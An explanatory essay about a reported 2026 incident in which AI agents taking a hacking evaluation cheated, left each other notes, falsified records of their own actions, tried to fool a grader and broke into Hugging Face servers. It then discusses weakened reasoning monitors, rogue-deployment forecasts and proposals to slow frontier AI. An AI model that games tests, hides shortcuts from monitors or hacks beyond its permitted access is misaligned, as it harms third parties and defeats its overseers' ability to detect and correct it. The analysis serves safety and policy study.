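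Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw was too limited to let agents reach the hidden string. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra cites an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible for this reason. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other notes in a shared system for downloading software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

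Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They kept going because they expected the grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the answer the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the agents' break-in as an attempt to find solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, which better explains why they attacked Hugging Face when they already had the answers. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat, and the damage to another company was a side effect.

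Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and linked it to the attack the next day. By then, agents running on a different model had found material left over from the earlier runs and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. A test that starts each agent in a clean environment would miss an agent's ability to use what earlier runs left behind.

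### The warnings before it

Earlier tests had shown that models could carry out such an attack. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated corporate network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had also described a model that targeted the test's own infrastructure when given a hacking task that was accidentally impossible.

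OpenAI also had warnings. In May, agents in training runs had left each other notes and reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had seen some of this. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the download system. A security alert on June 27 led responders to the agents' message board, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the run. After the download system crashed, OpenAI took it offline on July 5, repaired it and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The leaders of incident response hadn't understood what the messages meant.

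So the tests had measured ability fairly well, and by June OpenAI also had evidence of how the agents would use that ability. The attack is better evidence that a company can underreact to warnings than that tests fail to provide them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It did not build a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure until after the attack.

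OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that the automatic reviewer in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

This is good evidence that customers faced much less danger. It is less reassuring for research inside the company, where those protections were off. None of the three causes is rare there, since developers train agents to persist, large collections of tasks usually contain broken ones, and dividing work among agents is now normal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies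 in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions.

### What Cotra and others concluded

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research center at Georgetown University, called the attack a turning point. Toner (2026) described it as the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Platformer reported that the investigators' findings renewed debate over whether lawmakers should act faster to pace frontier development.

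In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Readers took this to mean a takeover within six months, so she added an explanation on August 30. She expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company. The group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and might eventually control how the company builds AI.

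Cotra's forecast, which runs to the end of February 2027, is about whether agents will be able to carry out a rogue deployment. Whether they would attempt one is a separate question. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and their plans were about the grader. Cotra was struck that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. But many of these agents had little to lose, because they thought they had already seen the answer in a way that would disqualify them. At least one agent that had promised to take such a risk backed out.

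"More than 50% of the way" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for this. Separately from that estimate, Cotra points out that the agents were trying to deceive an automatic grader and made little effort to hide from people. A later group that did try to hide might leave much weaker evidence, so a year without detected incidents after July wouldn't show that the problem had gone away.

### Tests that are too easy, or broken

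When two models both take over a whole simulated network every time, the test can't show which is stronger, or how much stronger the next one will be. OpenAI had the same problem when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a public hacking test. The developer then has to build a harder test, which takes more expert time as models get stronger.

A hard test can also include impossible tasks, which put the highest score a model can earn without cheating below 100%. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that in May, the best model on ExploitGym completed 157 of its 898 tasks, or 17%. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, only about 584 can be completed without cheating, and the model completed 27% of those. A later model that scored 80% would have to be cheating on some tasks, but a developer who didn't know that some were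 impossible would record a large gain in skill.

### Fewer runs, and more to read in each

Longer tasks mean fewer trials for the same computing budget. If a fault doesn't appear in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 days of agent time:

| Length of each run | Number of runs | Fault rate that a clean result still allows |
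|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 2 weeks | 71 | 1 in 24 |

If the company then set 10,000 agents to work for two weeks each, about 400 could misbehave even if the test had found no misbehavior.

Testers also have to read the results. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from the July agents. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services during the investigation and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. The falsifications they saw were small, fairly obvious experiments, but Cotra points out that more extensive ones could have been harder to spot.

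### Models that know they are in a test

A model that recognizes that its conduct is being tested can behave well until the test ends. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) asked whether deception could be distorting the results of its alignment audit. One consideration it listed was the model's limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation, a kind of reassurance that weakens as models become more capable.

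The July agents knew which test they were taking, had read the research paper about it, and had studied public versions of the grading code. They still misbehaved, because they were thinking about the grader and not about the people who might read the transcripts later. So recognizing a test doesn't always hide a fault, and here it made the misbehavior worse. But an agent that can research its grader this thoroughly could probably also work out what a test of honesty measures.

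Developers have started to check models for evaluation awareness, or recognition that they are being tested, and for deliberate underperformance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on both in its tests of chemical and biological danger. Such checks often depend on reading a model's written reasoning for statements that it may be in a test.

### How a cleaner record can mean a worse test

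The July agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the grader, which helped investigators reconstruct what had happened. Training can make agents stop writing about such attempts without making them stop trying.

Google described such a case on October 13 in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and the accompanying safety report. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well as its answers. A model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

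*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the reasoning's wording stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

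A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. To see what this does to a test, suppose the model took shortcuts on 100 of 1,000 tasks at first, and on 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Tasks with nothing suspicious in the reasoning | 911 | 920 |
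| Chance that one of these hides a shortcut | 1.2% | 5.0% |

Slightly more transcripts are clean at the end, but each clean one is four times as likely to conceal something. The 10% starting rate is invented, but any low rate would give about the same fourfold rise. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Even if developers avoid that mistake, other rewards can make reasoning harder to read. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a task in which a model had to track coin flips. A penalty for length led the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was thinking. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, according to Cheng, but nobody knew when it was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

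OpenAI still monitors its models mainly by reading their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to do this is "progressively diminishing". Astra can do much more than Sol without writing out any reasoning, so the same monitoring catches less.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing agents one at a time can also make them look safer than they are, because agents can learn to cheat from each other. The main message board in the July attack began when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours, and that over time most of the ideas they shared were ways to cheat.

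The method for falsifying records spread the same way. One agent posted a limited version, and more than a dozen worked to improve it. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that some agents with solvable tasks joined in too. One of them solved its task honestly, then confirmed for the others that their shortcut gave the same answer.

Suppose each agent can see the work of ten others, 2% of agents cheat unprompted, and half of those that see another agent cheat do the same. The chance that at least one of the ten cheats is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The overall cheating rate then rises from 2% to about 11% in one step, and it can rise again in the next. A developer that tested each agent on its own would have measured only the 2% rate.

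The July attack can't show how strong this effect is, because the great majority of agents on the board had impossible tasks and generally found the board while already looking for a way to cheat. But if agents do copy each other, catching one and failing its work may not stop the rest, because its method may already have spread.

### Whether AI can speed up safety work too

People who are less worried reply that AI will speed up safety research too. Some evidence already supports this. Anthropic's agents closed most of the gap in its experiment on supervising stronger models, and according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted detection first revealed the July attack. Three investigators also needed AI to read 1,300 very long transcripts in a few weeks.

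Some safety work doesn't speed up when AI accelerates development. Experts have to decide what to test for and whether to believe the results, and long test runs can't be hurried. Suppose a developer used to build a new model every 12 months and needed all 12 for safety work, including six months of human work that can't be sped up. AI then doubles the speed of everything else. The next model is ready in six months, but its safety work takes nine months, six of human work and three of automated work, so only two-thirds of it is finished by then.

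In general, if h is the fixed share of safety work, and AI makes capabilities research and the rest of safety work s times as fast:

share of safety work done per model = 1 / (1 + h(s − 1))

| Share of safety work with a fixed duration | Everything else 2x as fast | 5x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 71% | 53% |
| 25% | 80% | 50% | 31% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 18% |

These figures assume that every model needs the same amount of safety work. If a stronger model needs 50% more, the two-thirds falls to 44%. The shortfall also depends on research getting faster. At METR's central estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup at Anthropic, 74% of the safety work would get done with a fixed share of 50%. Google, however, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research in October.

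AI could close the gap by speeding up safety work more than capabilities research. If a quarter of the safety work has a fixed duration and models arrive twice as often, the other three-quarters has to go three times as fast. If models arrive four times as often, the fixed part alone takes all the available time, so automating the rest isn't enough and the fixed part has to shrink. More staff could divide some of it, and a method that works on one model might carry over to the next, so that nobody has to repeat the research. An automatic check that people had good reason to trust would help even more, because it would replace some of the human review.

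Trust is the hardest of these to get. METR found that agents are still bad at designing tests, and a poor test can look much like a good one until something goes wrong. A misaligned agent might also do the work badly on purpose. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that some models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. Using a second agent to check the first helps only if the two don't share faults, and the July agents readily adopted each other's cheats.

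The reply is therefore most convincing for work whose results people can check easily, such as finding security flaws or searching transcripts for known kinds of cheating, and weakest for deciding whether a model's good behavior is genuine. Even where automation works, it takes agents and chips that the developer could otherwise use to build its next model.

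## Proposals to slow the race and what stands in their way

If safety work can't keep up with AI research, the other option is to slow the research by holding back capability gains at the frontier. AI companies call this pacing. By the fall of 2026, the heads of most leading American developers had said they favored it.

### The calls for restraint

Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June. In late July, OpenAI's Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that, at about the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the petition.

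On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years pretraining models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He now accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Three days later Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, published his reasons for leaving. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes him saying the safety researchers he knows feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Companies reason in much the same way about what their rivals would do if they stopped.

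Amodei published his own essay on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in July but more capable could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

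1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

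Amodei committed Anthropic to taking only the first step unilaterally. He didn't promise to slow its model development if rivals carried on, and he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Evaluators don't slow a company down, but they could make a later promise to slow down believable, because rivals would find out sooner if someone broke it.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed. Two days earlier, however, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed slowing down.

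On September 13, President Trump told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that wouldn't happen, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He said "we could put guardrails", but he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins".

### What had changed by December

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump hosted the signing of a White House accord on "Super Intelligence", in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. None of these promises limits how fast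 a company may develop its models. The White House also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Anthropic then did more on its own than Amodei had promised. On November 30, he announced that it had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

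Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. The company had gone public earlier that month. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors didn't obviously punish it for the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

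The 14-day wait gives testers time with a finished model before it can help build its successor. This is valuable because the scenarios place much of the danger in internal use. But the wait hardly slows research. If each new model made progress 20% faster, working with the old model for another 14 days would set Anthropic back about 2.3 days. If each model doubled the pace, the delay would be seven days, so the wait slows research more as self-improvement gets stronger.

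A wait also limits how many generations of models can build on each other in a year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, and a 90-day wait allows at most four. Either limit would rule out an intelligence explosion that takes days, but even four generations in a year could bring very large gains.

OpenAI had already held back training runs and a model release. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. No American law yet requires a frontier developer to slow down.

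### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If four carmakers agreed to delay their next models by a year, their customers would lose a year of better cars. A court could view an agreement among AI companies to train more slowly similarly, and safety is not a reliable defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

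*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when doing so would clearly be beneficial. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic raised in June.

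Amodei therefore suggested that the government issue waivers, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. Both may be right, because they could be describing different kinds of cooperation. Two companies can exchange methods for detecting deception and still compete to build the best model, but a court is more likely to object if they agree to delay their next models, because that reduces competition between them.

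On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Companies can legally slow down if each decides independently, so the subscribers would have to show that the companies had an agreement. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage executives from talking, because a company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damages.

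*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about such an exemption in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which arrangements the government would not challenge, but private customers could still sue.

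A law that required every company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. Amodei asked for such a law in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement, but the larger obstacle to a general slowdown is getting Congress to act.

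### Four ways to buy time

The proposals differ in how many developers they would cover. The most ambitious is *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The estimates for the first two rows come from the leads over rivals discussed earlier.

| Mechanism | Who must comply | How to check | Testing time it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
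| Pause by one developer | That developer | Evaluators inside the company | 0–2 months before American rivals catch up |
| American agreement or law | All frontier developers in the United States | Evaluators, audits and penalties | 4–7 months, or 8–14 at half speed |
| Limits on compute | Everyone with enough chips for frontier work | Counts of chips, power use and records of work | From 2 months to several years for each year of progress |
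| Plan A | The United States and China, then other countries | Declared data centers that each side can inspect | About 10 years |

**A pause by one developer** is the easiest proposal to start and to abandon. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company can keep improving its algorithms while it delays a training run. When Anthropic begins pretraining in January, it can use whatever it has learned since November, so the delay will set it back by less than six weeks.

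**An American agreement or law** could use the longer lead over China to slow development. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. Even at half speed, the lead would last 14 months at most, so a two-year delay would require either China to slow down too or a much larger American lead.

**Limits on compute** can apply to research experiments, to the size of training runs, or to both. The table gives rough estimates, from Greenblatt's formula, of how long what is now a year's progress would take under each limit, if half of progress comes from software and research labor stays the same.

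| Compute for capabilities research | Training compute keeps growing | Training compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 24 months |
| Cut by half | 14 months | 33 months |
| Cut by 90% | 18 months | 68 months |

Limiting experiments alone would do little to slow the race, because doubling research labor would more than cancel out halving research compute. A useful limit would have to cover the chips that run automated researchers as well as those that run their experiments. Inspectors would then have to tell capabilities work from safety work, which is hard when both involve training the same model. Anthropic dropped a planned check of this split during METR's assessment, so even this willing company has not yet shown that outsiders can make the distinction.

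**Plan A** would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but it thinks governments can slow it until the world is ready. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in notes to an interview with Kokotajlo that the United States and China would have to comply first. Each would regulate its own companies and could check what the other was doing.

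The two countries would begin by declaring their data centers and stopping all new training runs, though companies could still run existing models for customers. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while copies of a finished model can run separately. Inspectors could therefore hinder training but still allow customer use by restricting the connections between groups of chips. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the results match. After long negotiations, development would resume at a slower pace.

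Reinforcement learning makes limits on AI training harder to police. Much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks and recording the results, which can look like ordinary use. A company could collect this data on permitted chips and do the remaining training elsewhere. Inspectors would need to examine what the models were doing as well as how the chips were connected.

Plan A estimates that about 99% of the world's AI computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. It puts the cost of the first verification equipment below $10 billion and estimates that later equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. These costs are small compared with what a decade's delay would cost the AI industry. The political obstacles are much larger, and there may be little time to overcome them. Since Plan A came out, the team behind it has moved its forecast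 for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027.

### If China doesn't join

If only American companies slowed down, they would eventually lose their lead. Parekh says both Washington and Beijing declined Amodei's proposal in September. An incident hotline is a much smaller commitment than a limit on training, so it is weak evidence that China would accept such a limit.

Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America can slow China in other ways and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This is a good answer to the objection that any delay is too risky, but a weaker one for a delay of several years, because export controls may push China to build its own chips and give it a reason to distrust American offers.

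Racing could also help China catch up. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. The company would have given up safety work for a lead that theft could erase. Anthropic is using part of its delay to protect its next model's weights, so a short pause could leave the United States further ahead than a rushed release would.

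Secret projects would be a danger even if China signed an agreement. Suppose a country hid 1% of the computing power now available to AI researchers and had as much research labor as they have today. By Greenblatt's formula, its software would improve about an eighth as fast as it would with all of that computing power. The project would fall behind legal developers if they were still moving at a quarter of today's speed. But if everyone else had stopped, it would gain more than a year of software progress, at today's pace, in a decade. This is one reason the AI Futures Project prefers slow, open development to a permanent pause.

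### Whether anyone can check software progress

Inspectors can count chips, but better training methods are harder to track because they can fit in a short document. If software efficiency triples each year, a fixed limit on the size of training runs would allow 243 times as much effective compute after five years. To hold effective compute steady, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

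Limiting chips also slows software progress, but how much depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. If they do, limits on compute are easier to get around. If they don't, a shortage of compute would have restrained explosive progress even without an agreement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. Policing research requires much more intrusive inspections than counting chips. The draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. It accepts these risks on the grounds that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

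### Whether the leading companies would gain

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. A limit on everyone's speed tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, and Anthropic was ahead. Anthropic had also adopted the testing and auditing practices that Amodei wanted the government to require of others.

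Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. An AI evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the employees they work beside will eventually apply to join them. Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

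The METR assessment partly supports this criticism, because Anthropic decided what METR could see and how much of the evidence it could publish. Public money for salaries and legal powers to demand records would address much of Karpf's objection. Amodei's November proposals go part of the way, because he wants a law to require embedded evaluators. He also opposes using federal law to protect companies from liability or stop states from passing stricter rules.

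Mowshowitz supports those two positions but still considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". A rule could therefore favor Anthropic and still be too weak to make its models safe. Congress could reduce Anthropic's advantage by setting the rules itself and exempting smaller companies whose models are far from the frontier.

### What happens when a pause ends

Factories can keep making chips during a pause in AI training. Suppose developers stop all research and training for two years while the supply of chips keeps growing as usual. If half of progress comes from computing power, the new chips will let developers make up a year of progress as soon as the pause ends. The pause will have delayed AI by one year instead of two, and the first new model could improve on the last one by much more than testers are used to.

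Governments could prevent this by raising the limits gradually or by restricting chip production. Plan A also includes a way to undo the growth in computing power if the agreement collapses. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new chips, or put its new data centers where the other could destroy them without attacking its home territory. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

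These measures address the surge, but they make the agreement harder to sign. A government would have to let its main rival disable equipment that its economy increasingly depended on, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could disable it too. A short pause doesn't need these measures because few extra chips accumulate in six weeks.

### The case against slowing down

Some people oppose any deliberate slowdown. Trump rejects the warnings and is unwilling to risk losing to China. Skeptics can also point out that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that it did little economic damage, as Amodei acknowledges. He and Cotra worry about what more capable agents would do, but that has to be forecast, and AI forecasts have often been wrong.

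Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. Opponents could say the same in 2026 and propose waiting for the models of 2028. He replies that today's models can already deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have plenty to study. The July attack makes that reply convincing. Waiting would also mean building more capable models before doing the research that is supposed to make them safe.

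Slowing AI development would delay its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would immediately prevent half of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would take about 8.2 billion lives, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. For a 10-year delay, the threshold is nearly four points.

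This calculation counts only people alive today, and it favors speed because it leaves out the years needed to test and distribute new treatments. Even so, it doesn't justify every slowdown. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% could still oppose a delay if they expected developers to waste the time.

Anthropic's delay offers a little evidence about how a company would use extra time. The delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Extra time may do less for alignment than for security, because engineers know how to repair most security flaws once they find them but have no comparable method for repairing a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of testing.
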